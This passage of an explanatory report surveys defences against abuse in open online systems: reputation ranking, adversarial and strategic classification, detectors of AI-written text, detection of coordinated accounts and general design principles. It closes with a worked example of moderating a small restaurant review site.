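| 5 machine-written papers | +3.1 | −10.4 | −21.9 | +3.0 |
| 50 machine-written papers | −61.4 | −2.3 | −33.1 | +18.2 |
| 400 citations from fake accounts | −61.8 | +42.0 | −16.0 | +39.0 |
| 400 citations from a colluding group | −61.8 | −10.7 | −42.9 | +39.4 |

The minimum penalized large attacks most severely, but it was the least accurate of the four for honest accounts. The gap widened when citations were a weaker indicator of quality, with the match falling to 0.31 for the minimum and 0.49 for the average. A few machine-written papers still benefited attackers, because the alarm has to allow for the uncited papers that honest authors sometimes write.

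These results don't settle which rule is best. The geometric mean, which multiplies the signals together and takes a root, also made every attack in the tests backfire, and it ranked honest people more accurately. All the data were artificial, and the attacks followed fixed plans. Prost says the comparison needs repeating with attackers who adapt to each rule.

The simulations also assume that an account's owner is behind the fake citations it receives, but a rival could send them instead. In the tests, 20 citations from fake accounts lowered the newcomer's rank by 60 points, which would make the minimum a powerful tool for slander. MagMell would make this harder by requiring an existing member or an institution to vouch for most new accounts, but the simulations don't measure how well that would work.

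Even without an attack, about 7% of honest accounts lost rank because of an alarm, and half of those lost more than about 35 percentage points. The design sends an account to a human reviewer if an alarm lowers its rank by at least 10 points. In a more varied population, this happened to 9.5% of honest people with unusual habits, such as reading very fast, and to 3.5% of the others.

An alarm that flags only the most unusual 2% of accounts can also miss a large conspiracy. In a simulation where 5% of authors colluded, such alarms left the colluders 34 points above honest authors of the same quality, compared with 45 points without alarms. When Prost added a fixed limit on how often authors could return citations, the colluders ended up 27 points below the honest authors.

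In MagMell, readers also stake some of their reputation when they praise or criticise a paper. They gain reputation if later readers agree with them and lose it if not. This worked much better for praise. By the time the system settled an assessment, a praised paper had on average 79 independent readers and a criticised one had 1.4, so 98% of honest criticisms ended without a verdict. Hiding the criticism from the ranking didn't help, because few people were reading those papers anyway. Setting aside 15% of everyone's reading for criticised papers reduced the share without a verdict to 81%, but the match between rank and quality fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

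## Do detection and secret rules hold up against attackers who adapt?

Many sites use a classifier, a program that learns from past examples to label each new contribution as honest or abusive. This works only if new abuse resembles past abuse. Spammers and review sellers respond to the classifier by changing the features it relies on, whereas tumours don't change in response to a program that recognises them in scans. Email providers found that retraining helps only after some of the new abuse has got through.

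### Predicting the disguise

One alternative is to predict how attackers will respond and correct for it beforehand. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game with points. The spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses 1 point for each word he adds to disguise it. He looks for the fewest added words that will get the message past the filter, and adds them if there are fewer than 20. The filter loses 1 point for each spam message it misses and 10 for each legitimate message it blocks.

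An ordinary filter asks how often spam looks like the message in front of it. The improved filter also counts all the spam that the spammer would disguise to look like that message:

chance that spam now looks like this = chance that it looked like this already + chance that the spammer would make it look like this

Suppose 5 in 1,000 honest messages look a certain way, but only 1 in 1,000 spam messages do. If half of all mail is spam, a message that looks this way is probably honest. But if the spammer would disguise another 50 in 1,000 spam messages to look the same, the odds become about 10 to 1 that such a message is spam.

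Dalvi and colleagues tested this on messages from a linguistics mailing list:

| | Spam missed (of 481) | Honest messages blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, spammers don't adapt | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spammers adapt | 481 | 2 |
| Improved filter, spammers adapt | 93 | 0 |

The improved filter also blocked fewer honest messages, because spammers now disguised their mail and a message that still looked openly like spam was more likely to be honest. When spammers could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the improved one missed 164.

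The improved filter had a big advantage, because it was given the spammers' costs and the spammers didn't know it was designed to anticipate their changes. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Spammers added words that were typical of honest mail, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammers then dropped the words, which made them typical of honest mail again. The improved filter still did better than the ordinary one in every round.

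### Moving the threshold in advance

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the designer publishes the rule. People then change whatever the rule measures, as long as being accepted is worth the money or effort. One example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their home, which predicts success at school until parents start buying books they never read.

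Suppose a marketplace scores sellers from 0 to 100, and those above 60 are reliable. A "trusted seller" badge is worth $200 in extra profit, and raising a score artificially costs $10 a point. If the threshold for the badge is 60, any seller above 40 will pay to reach it. The marketplace can correct for this by raising the threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + value of the badge / cost per point = 60 + 200 / 10 = 80

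Now only sellers who started above 60 find the badge worth paying for, so the right sellers get it. But many reliable sellers have to pay for points they didn't need before, and the correction fails for sellers whose costs are unusual:

| Seller | Starting score | Cost per point | Cost of the badge at 60 | Cost of the badge at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, high score | 85 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
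| Reliable, modest score | 65 | $10 | $0 | $150 |
| Reliable, modest score, high costs | 65 | $20 | $0 | $300, so gives up |
| Unreliable | 55 | $10 | $50 | $250, so gives up |
| Unreliable, with cheap fake accounts | 55 | $5 | $25 | $125 |

The stricter threshold hurts reliable sellers with modest scores, especially those who find it expensive to raise them. It also fails to stop the unreliable seller with the lowest costs.

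Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that this trade-off is general. Under fairly natural assumptions about costs, any threshold that makes the classifier more accurate against gaming also raises the average cost for people who deserve to pass. They illustrated this with 301,536 US credit scores. Among people who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a higher threshold would burden Black borrowers more. Milli and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold between the two extremes, or raising it gradually as people learn to game the rule.

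Real classifiers use many measurements, which can make the best rule much harder to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where each profile has a fixed difficulty and moving to a harder one takes effort equal to the difference. When the effort of changing profiles can follow any pattern, they proved that no efficient method can even get close to the best rule, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this kind of result to finding a rule that no small change would improve.

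Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of which were spam. They assigned a high cost to changes that would make spam less profitable, such as removing a link, and a low cost to changes in length. Their classifier beat a standard one once spammers did even a little gaming, even when the assumed costs were quite wrong. But the researchers simulated the gaming, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would respond.

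### Rewarding real improvement

In the marketplace example, sellers could only raise their scores artificially. In practice, a seller could also raise a score by delivering faster, which the marketplace would welcome. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a rule can make people choose real improvement over gaming.

One of their examples is a site that ranks restaurants by reviews and number of visitors. A restaurant can buy reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both measures. Suppose $1,000 spent on food raises each measure by 2 points, while $1,000 spent on either trick raises one measure by 3. If the site counts only reviews, buying reviews is the better investment. If it adds the two measures together, better food earns 4 points and either trick earns 3.

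A rule that rewards real improvement exists if:

(review points from better food / review points from buying reviews) + (visit points from better food / visit points from paying for check-ins) ≥ 1

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. If tricks become cheaper, so that $1,000 buys 5 points, the sum falls to 0.8. The restaurant can then match the effect of better food by spending $400 on each trick, with $200 left over. No choice of weights can fix this, nor can any more complicated rule that gives a better rank for higher measures.

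A third measure, such as how many customers come back, could help. If better food raises it by 2 points and faking raises it by 5, the sum rises to 1.2 and a suitable rule exists again. This works only if each measure has to be faked separately. If the same fake accounts can post reviews, check in and pose as returning customers, the extra measure adds little. Prost's method of ranking by the weakest signal has the same problem.

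The site also needs to know roughly what each trick costs, and the restaurant has to understand the rule well enough to respond to it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops the second assumption by studying people who only partly know the rule.

### What a good detector does to a million reviews

Even before attackers adapt, a detector's value depends on how common abuse is. Suppose a site has a million reviews, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the honest reviews. The site removes everything the detector flags:

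| | 10% of reviews are fake | 1% of reviews are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews removed | 95,000 | 9,500 |
| Fake reviews missed | 5,000 | 500 |
| Honest reviews removed | 18,000 | 19,800 |
| Share of removed reviews that were fake | 84% | 32% |

The site removes about five fakes for every honest review in the first case, but two honest reviews for every fake in the second. To get back to 84%, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.18% of honest reviews.

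A successful detector can therefore end up removing mostly honest reviews. If it deters nine-tenths of the cheats, it still removes nearly as many honest reviews as before but catches far fewer fakes. If the remaining cheats then learn to evade it half the time, it removes just as many honest reviews, and only 20% of the reviews it removes are fake.

A site can reduce the harm by having people check flagged reviews before removing them. In the second case, checking the 29,300 flagged reviews at one minute each would take about 490 hours. The site could also act automatically on only the clearest cases, but it would then miss more fakes.

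### Speed and secrecy

*Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes a cycle of four phases in the company's defences, which were then checking 25 billion actions a day. In the first phase, an attack begins and continues until Facebook detects it. In the second, Facebook prepares a response. In the third, the response works until the attacker notices it, and in the fourth, the attacker looks for a way around it. Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases, when the attacker has the advantage, and lengthen the last two.

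Speed often mattered more than accuracy. Stein and colleagues would rather wrongly flag 2% today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If those rates apply to the users affected, that means 20 mistakes instead of 1,000. In one phishing attack, each stolen account helped to steal more, so the number of messages grew for hours before the system detected the attack in the eighth hour.

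To lengthen the last two phases, Facebook hid its responses and relied on signals that were expensive for attackers to change. Changing the text of a message is easy, but sending it from different internet addresses means paying for a botnet or something similar. Facebook let suspected phishers keep seeing the messages they had sent, while hiding those messages from the intended victims. An attacker might not realise for some time that the attack had stopped working, and would then have to guess how Facebook had detected it.

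Critics of secrecy argue that it doesn't last. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out by watching which contributions get through. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek gave efficient methods for learning enough about certain simple classifiers to attack them, and demonstrated the methods on spam data. Merchants selling fake Twitter accounts in the early 2010s partly evaded a new detector within two weeks. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs' principle plan for attackers learning the rules, but two weeks of protection can still be useful, especially if the operator can change the detector again.

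Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Professional cheats can spend months testing a hidden rule, while an honest person who sells a few things a year can't. A secret rule also doesn't encourage real improvement very well, because people don't know what it rewards.

The strongest objection to secrecy is that it makes mistakes harder to correct. If a site hides an honest person's posts without telling them, they don't know there is anything to appeal. Even someone who knows about the decision can't easily contest it without knowing the reason. Facebook's hidden response would have had the same effect on an innocent user as on a phisher.

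Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since February 2024, a platform that removes a post or makes it less visible must normally tell the user why. All but small companies must also let users complain. The duty to give reasons doesn't cover deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so a platform needn't tell a spammer how it detected the spam. But the platform itself decides which posts fall under this exception, so an honest user whom it mistakes for a bulk spammer may get no explanation.

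Some rules work nearly as well when they are public. Google tells bulk mailers what rate of spam complaints it will tolerate, but a spammer who knows the limit still has to send mail that few people complain about. X publishes the formula for Community Notes, which lets attackers study it but also lets researchers produce findings that X can use to improve it. Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may work well only if they stay secret. The case for secrecy is strongest for signals that are easy to fake once attackers know about them, and weakest for the standards people have to meet and the reasons for punishing them.

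### Can software recognise machine-written text?

Language models have made wording one of the easiest things to change, so sites have become interested in software that detects AI writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 passages written by people before 2020, and on versions of the same passages generated by four AI models.

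The best detector, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. On short texts such as reviews, its error rates mostly stayed below 1%, according to the technology news site The Decoder, although it missed 2% of the restaurant reviews written by one model. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on the same study, reports that open-source tools wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-written.

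Jabarian and Imas recommend that an organisation decide what share of human text it is willing to flag wrongly, such as 0.5%, and compare how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. Only Pangram met the 0.5% limit without missing much more AI text. On a site with 900,000 honest reviews, that limit still allows 4,500 false accusations. The human sample included only 300 reviews of products and restaurants, so a detector that wrongly flagged none of them could still have a true error rate of about 1%, or 9,000 of the site's honest reviews.

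A test of newer models found a clearer weakness. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave three detectors 495 human passages of about 500 words, along with passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In half of the AI passages, the model was imitating a particular author:

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Ordinary AI passages missed | AI passages imitating an author missed |
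|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

The detectors missed about a quarter of the imitated scientific writing, which is a problem for a site like arXiv. Reviews may be harder to judge because most are much shorter than these passages.

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction. But the same company's detector reliably recognised human writing in a test by the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Some other detectors there wrongly flagged every human text. A detector's accuracy on one kind of writing therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another. Companies can also change their software without notice.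 Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race and recommend regular public audits.

The bigger problem for an open system is that AI writing isn't the same as abuse. Suppose 10% of a million reviews are fake, AI wrote 80% of the fakes, and 20% of honest reviewers used AI to translate or tidy up their reviews. A perfect AI detector would flag 80,000 fakes and 180,000 honest reviews. At curl, nearly every security report now involves AI, including the ones that reveal real flaws. A detector is more useful where the rules forbid AI writing, as on a forum meant only for human conversation.

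### What accounts do together

Behaviour is often harder to fake than wording, because a program can rewrite a review in seconds but can't give an account five years of ordinary activity overnight. *Towards Trustworthy Social Computing Systems* (Viswanath, 2016) describes two ways to use an account's history. The first learns what normal activity looks like and flags accounts that depart from it, so it doesn't need examples of each new attack. The second, Stamper, looks for groups of fake accounts.

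An attacker's accounts can be detectable as a group even when each one looks normal. Suppose 10% of a site's active accounts are less than a month old. One new account rating a restaurant isn't suspicious, but if 40 of a restaurant's 100 raters are new, that is almost certainly not due to chance. The attacker can use older accounts instead, but has to buy them or wait for them to age.

Sherry He and colleagues later found direct evidence for this approach among Amazon products whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook. These products shared reviewers unusually often because their sellers drew on the same pool of recruits. This overlap was a strong sign that a seller had bought reviews, and sellers would need many more recruits to reduce it, not just better writing. Facebook's engineers had a similar experience with malicious software that posted from people's own computers. Internet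 addresses didn't help them detect it because the real owner used the same machine. The most effective signal was other users marking the posts as spam.

Coordination can also be honest. A restaurant may attract 40 new raters because a newspaper praised it, and members of a club may all review the same hotel after a trip. An operator can use the pattern to decide where to look, but still has to find out what caused it.

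Campaigns are also harder to detect from behaviour when they are small or slow, like the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Swarms of AI personas could make groups harder to spot too, because each account would build its own history. An attacker would still have to run those accounts for months before using them, and would lose the work put into any account a site caught.

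## Which general design principles have been proposed, and does the evidence support them?

Every defence described so far fails against some attackers, so operators usually have to combine several. Since 1975, a number of people have proposed general principles for doing that.

### Seven lists of advice

The oldest list of principles comes from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight, based on experience with Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once. For example, *least privilege* means giving each user and program only the powers they need, and *open design* is a version of Kerckhoffs' principle. Smith (2012) judged that five of the eight were still thriving, while designers had mostly given up on the other three, including simplicity. Companies sell new features, and each one makes a system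 more complicated. The principles are meant to stop unauthorised use, but abusers mostly do things the software allows.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, asked why some villages had shared a forest, fishery or irrigation canal for generations without ruining it. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* lists eight features that these lasting arrangements had in common, such as clear rules about who may use the resource.

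In 2012 Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University and Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan published *Building Successful Online Communities*, a book of advice written with colleagues. It turns findings from psychology and economics into short "design claims", which *OC Kraut Design Claims* lists by chapter. Resnick had also worked on the Slashdot study, the model of cheap pseudonyms and the influence limiter, so some of the claims summarise research described earlier.

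The programmer Jeff Atwood advises designers to assume from the start that some users will try to wreck their site. He wrote this in *Designing For Evil*, a post on the blog Coding Horror, while building Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on safety at technology companies, gives engineers four rules in *Executive Summary For Software Engineers*. The first is "Nothing should ever be unlimited".

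Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in the online journal Nakamoto in 2020 that important mechanisms should be *credibly neutral*, meaning that anyone can see from the rules that they don't favour particular people. In 2026, Prost set out six constraints for reputation systems, based on earlier research and simulations.

| Principle | Saltzer and Schroeder | Ostrom | Kraut and colleagues | Atwood | Integrity Institute | Buterin | Prost |
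|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit every action | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Give newcomers little power and let it grow | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Make undoing cheaper than damaging | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Make people bear the cost of their bad acts | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Make reputation slower to earn than to lose | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
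| Anchor trust somewhere | – | Partly | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Use signals that take different tricks to fake | Partly | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Assume attackers know the rules | Yes | – | Opposed for rewards | – | – | Yes | Yes |

The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because later writers drew on earlier ones and on the same few websites.

### What makes shared resources last

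Ostrom's list has had by far the most systematic testing. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, went through 91 studies and recorded which features were present in 77 cases of success or failure. Many studies didn't mention every feature, so the totals differ:

| Feature | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
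|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |

These associations are strong, but they don't prove that the features caused the success. In one study of 95 forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. Researchers at Arizona State University later tested the features and found that a community can succeed without all eight, and that some combinations help more than others (ASU News, *What makes communities successful in managing their shared resources*, 2016).

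An open system also has a resource its users can exhaust, the time of its readers and moderators. But the first feature on Ostrom's list is a clear boundary around the users, which an open system lacks by design. If Wikipedia turned strangers away, it would lose most of its future editors, whereas a fishing village that did so would lose little.

Cox and colleagues report that many critics thought the boundaries in Ostrom's original principle too rigid, and one pointed out that rights to a resource can weaken gradually with distance. A website can similarly let anyone post but reserve stronger powers, such as deleting other people's posts, for members with a good record. The finding about monitors also fits volunteer moderators, who use the forums they look after, though none of the 77 cases involved moderating a website.

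### Limits and growing powers

Limiting how much each account can do in a day limits the harm it can do before somebody notices. The Integrity Institute tells engineers to work out the most that one person might need from a feature and enforce that as a hard limit. In early 2022, missing limits regularly led to incidents on the code-hosting site GitLab, according to the company's *Rate Limit Architecture Working Group*. This is good evidence for having some limit, but it doesn't show that limits deter determined abusers.

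It is hard to set a rate limit that stops attackers without also blocking legitimate users. SQRL's *Rate limiters*, a guide to a programming language for anti-abuse rules, suggests starting with a maximum of three sign-ups per internet address every ten minutes. Everyone at a university may share one address, so if four students sign up right after a lecture, the limit would block the fourth. An attacker can avoid the limit by using many addresses.

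Atwood describes how this happened at the classified ads site Craigslist. Craigslist blocked duplicate ads and repeated posts from one IP address, required an email account and a CAPTCHA, and let users flag spam. Spammers could buy a program that added random text to each ad, posted through borrowed IP addresses, opened Gmail accounts, read the CAPTCHAs and reposted anything users had flagged. Some categories reportedly became more than 90% spam. When Craigslist began phoning people with a code, spammers offered free ringtones to people who would take the call and enter the code for them.

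Prost suggests basing limits on what a human being can do. People read about 238 words a minute, so a 7,000-word paper takes about half an hour, and someone who submits a review five minutes after opening it can't have read it all. But honest people skim too, and a program can wait half an hour before submitting. If accounts are free, an attacker can run a thousand of them at human speed.

Many sites therefore give new accounts fewer powers. Integrity Institute's *Graduated Features* compares this to a video game in which players unlock new tools as they progress. A newcomer might be allowed to post but not to message strangers. An attacker then has to build a record on each account before it becomes useful.

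A record predicts behaviour to some extent. In *Reputation Systems for Open Collaboration*, Adler, de Alfaro and colleagues (2010) describe WikiTrust, a program they built to score Wikipedia's authors by whether other people keep their edits. On the English Wikipedia, authors with very low scores made 77% of the changes that others later undid, measured by words changed. But 42% of their work survived, because many of them were competent newcomers, and blocking them all would have lost that work.

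In 2018 Wikipedia's editors voted to let only confirmed accounts (usually those at least four days old with ten edits) publish new articles directly. The Signpost (2018), the community's newspaper, reports 88.8% support. This shows that established editors liked the rule, but the people it affects most had little say. In an earlier attempt to protect the site, Wikipedia had begun steering newcomers towards writing drafts for volunteers to review. infoDOCKET (2014) relays a finding that this seems to have substantially reduced the number of successful articles by newcomers, presumably because of the long review queue. A site that requires approval for each new power needs enough people to review the requests.

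### Undoing damage and paying for it

The best evidence for making damage easy to undo comes from Wikipedia, where restoring a page often takes less effort than vandalising it. Undoing the damage doesn't help when the harm happens immediately, as when someone publishes a person's home address or a shopper buys a bad product because of a fake review.

Easy undoing also gives vandals a quick way to remove good work. WikiTrust makes that risky by judging each edit against a later version of the page:

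quality = (difference between the old and later versions − difference between the edited and later versions) / size of the edit

Suppose Ann adds 100 words to a page and a later version keeps 80 of them. The later version differs from the one before her edit by 80 words and from Ann's by 20, so her edit scores (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.6. If Mal deletes a paragraph and somebody puts it back, Mal's edit scores −1, the lowest possible score. Mal therefore can't attack Ann's reputation without risking his own. Like Wikipedia's other defences, this scoring is weak on pages that few people watch.

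More generally, people should bear the consequences of their own bad acts. The complaints to Visa and Mastercard about spammers' banks are good evidence that this can work, at least for the sellers of pirated software. A website can impose smaller penalties. On Stack Overflow, someone who votes an answer down loses one point of reputation, which discourages careless or spiteful votes.

People may also withhold honest criticism when they can be identified. On eBay, where people could see who had rated them, feedback was overwhelmingly positive, partly because users feared retaliation. Junior scientists have similar reasons not to criticise senior scientists under their own names.

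Prost simulated reviewers who stake reputation on each judgment and lose it if the judgment turns out to be wrong. The table shows what share of clearly overrated papers they criticised:

| Reviewer | Equal penalties for wrong praise and wrong criticism | Double penalty for wrong criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 42% | 36% |
| Very cautious | 19% | 13% |

Caution reduced criticism more than the extra penalty did. The people most willing to criticise would probably be those with reputation to spare, so published criticism would lean towards established members' views. Prost proposes giving lower-ranked members a few protected criticisms, but hasn't tested the idea. Letting critics use pseudonyms would help against retaliation, as long as the site can still hold them to account.

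### Penalties that people can walk away from

Prost also argues that a reputation should take longer to earn than to lose, so that nobody can profit by repeatedly building one up and then cheating. Buyers already behave somewhat like this on eBay, where a seller's first negative rating led to a sharp drop in sales.

Whitewashing puts a ceiling on such penalties:

largest effective penalty = value of the old account − value of a new account + cost of opening a new account

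Suppose a seller's account is worth $500 in future profits, a new account is worth $100, and opening one costs 26 cents for a phone number. Raising the penalty above $400.26 has no extra effect, because the seller will open a new account instead of accepting it. For a seller whose account is worth only $100, that limit is 26 cents.

The same problem affects Ostrom's growing penalties. A village can warn someone the first time and fine them the second because it knows who they are. On a site with free accounts, someone who has been warned can open a new account and be treated as a first-time offender again.

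Adler and colleagues dealt with this by starting new users almost at zero, since vandals who scored lower than a new user would open new accounts. In Prost's simulations, a new account ranked above 27% of the others, and 23% of honest members would have ranked higher if they had started again. Prost concludes that a scoring formula can't remove the temptation to start again, so the sign-up process has to make new identities harder to get.

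### Who to trust, and on what evidence

Anchoring trust means calculating it from particular people. Scuttlebutt's *Design Challenge* describes a social network that does this separately for each user, who communicates only with people they chose to follow. A thousand fake accounts can't reach someone who follows none of them. This works for keeping up with friends, but a person looking for a plumber wants advice from strangers. The operator can help with that by choosing the people from whom trust is calculated, but those people become targets.

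This principle also conflicts with credible neutrality. Buterin's first rule is not to write specific people into a mechanism, but a list of trusted accounts does this. Any useful score that treats all accounts alike, however, is open to Sybil attacks. Buterin gives the rule "any post that five people flag as being bad does not get shown" as an example of neutrality, but if accounts cost 26 cents each, anyone could hide any post for $1.30. Buterin accepts less neutral methods in the meantime, such as having a central organisation check that each account belongs to a different person.

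Using several signals helps only if each takes a different trick to fake. Prost formalizes this in a theorem on ranking by the weakest signal. On X, for example, people notice a "ratio", when a reply gets more likes than the post it answers. Anyone who can buy likes can also buy a ratio, so it is not the separate sign of readers' opinions that it appears to be. Craigslist's checks did require different tricks, but spammers still got past them because one program performed all the tricks easily.

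### Rules that everyone can see

Saltzer and Schroeder, Buterin, and Prost all say a system should withstand attackers who know its rules. Buterin adds that the rules should be simple and shouldn't change often. If a formula has fifty adjustable numbers, an operator can probably find settings that favour a friend, and each change is another chance to do so.

Kraut and colleagues claim that people game rewards less when they don't know exactly how to qualify for them. Frequent changes can help for the same reason, since attackers can adapt quickly. Sellers of fake Twitter accounts, for example, needed only weeks to adapt to a new detector.

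An operator can partly satisfy both sides by keeping its standards public and stable and only its detection signals private. According to Smith, a 2009 textbook by Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek similarly advises that secrets in computer security should be few and easy to replace. Buterin also suggests that measures that aren't neutral should expire on a set date unless someone makes the case for renewing them.

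### Defending a small review site

Suppose a restaurant review site's 10,000 members post 1,000 reviews a month, 100 of which are fake. Companies that sell reviews post 80 of the fakes from four new accounts, 20 per account. Restaurant owners' friends post the other 20, one per account. Two volunteer moderators have 20 hours a month between them, and checking a review takes six minutes, so they can check 200 of the 1,000.

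If they choose reviews at random and recognise every fake they read, they will remove about 20. The site's first step should be a button that removes everything an account has posted, and can restore it if the moderators made a mistake. There is a 99% chance that their sample includes at least one of the 20 reviews from any given seller's account:

1 − 0.8^20 = 0.99

The moderators would then remove about 83 fakes in the same 20 hours, without asking anything more of honest members. Even if they recognised only half of the fakes they read, they would remove about 72.

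The site should also limit each account to 20 reviews a month, so that nobody can post a thousand overnight. A much tighter limit could backfire. If each account could post only five, the sellers would spread their 80 reviews over 16 accounts, and the moderators would have only a 67% chance of finding each one.

The sellers may soon work out what is happening and use a separate account for every review. Requiring a phone number would cost them about $21 for 80 accounts, which wouldn't stop them if each review sells for $5. A better second step is to show reviews from new accounts immediately, but leave them out of a restaurant's score for a week. During that week, if a restaurant has received at least three reviews from new accounts that month, the moderators read them.

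Suppose the sellers had sold eight reviews to each of ten restaurants, so this picks out all 80, along with 60 honest ones. Checking these 140 reviews takes 14 hours, which leaves four hours for random checks and two for appeals.

| Stage | Fakes removed | Fakes left |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 20 | 80 |
| Removing everything from a caught account | 83 | 17 |
| Sellers switch to one review per account | 20 | 80 |
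| Delaying new accounts' reviews and checking clusters | 81 | 19 |

A seller could avoid the new check by posting only two fake reviews per restaurant each month, but would then need 40 customers instead of ten to sell as many reviews. A rival could also buy obvious fakes for a restaurant to get it into trouble, so moderators should remove the reviews without punishing the restaurant.

Deposits and identity checks can wait, because they would burden thousands of honest members to catch the 19 remaining fakes. Owners' friends post nearly all of these, and reading every review that might be fake would take about 80 more hours a month. If a restaurant has 50 reviews averaging four stars, one fake five-star review raises its average by only 0.02.
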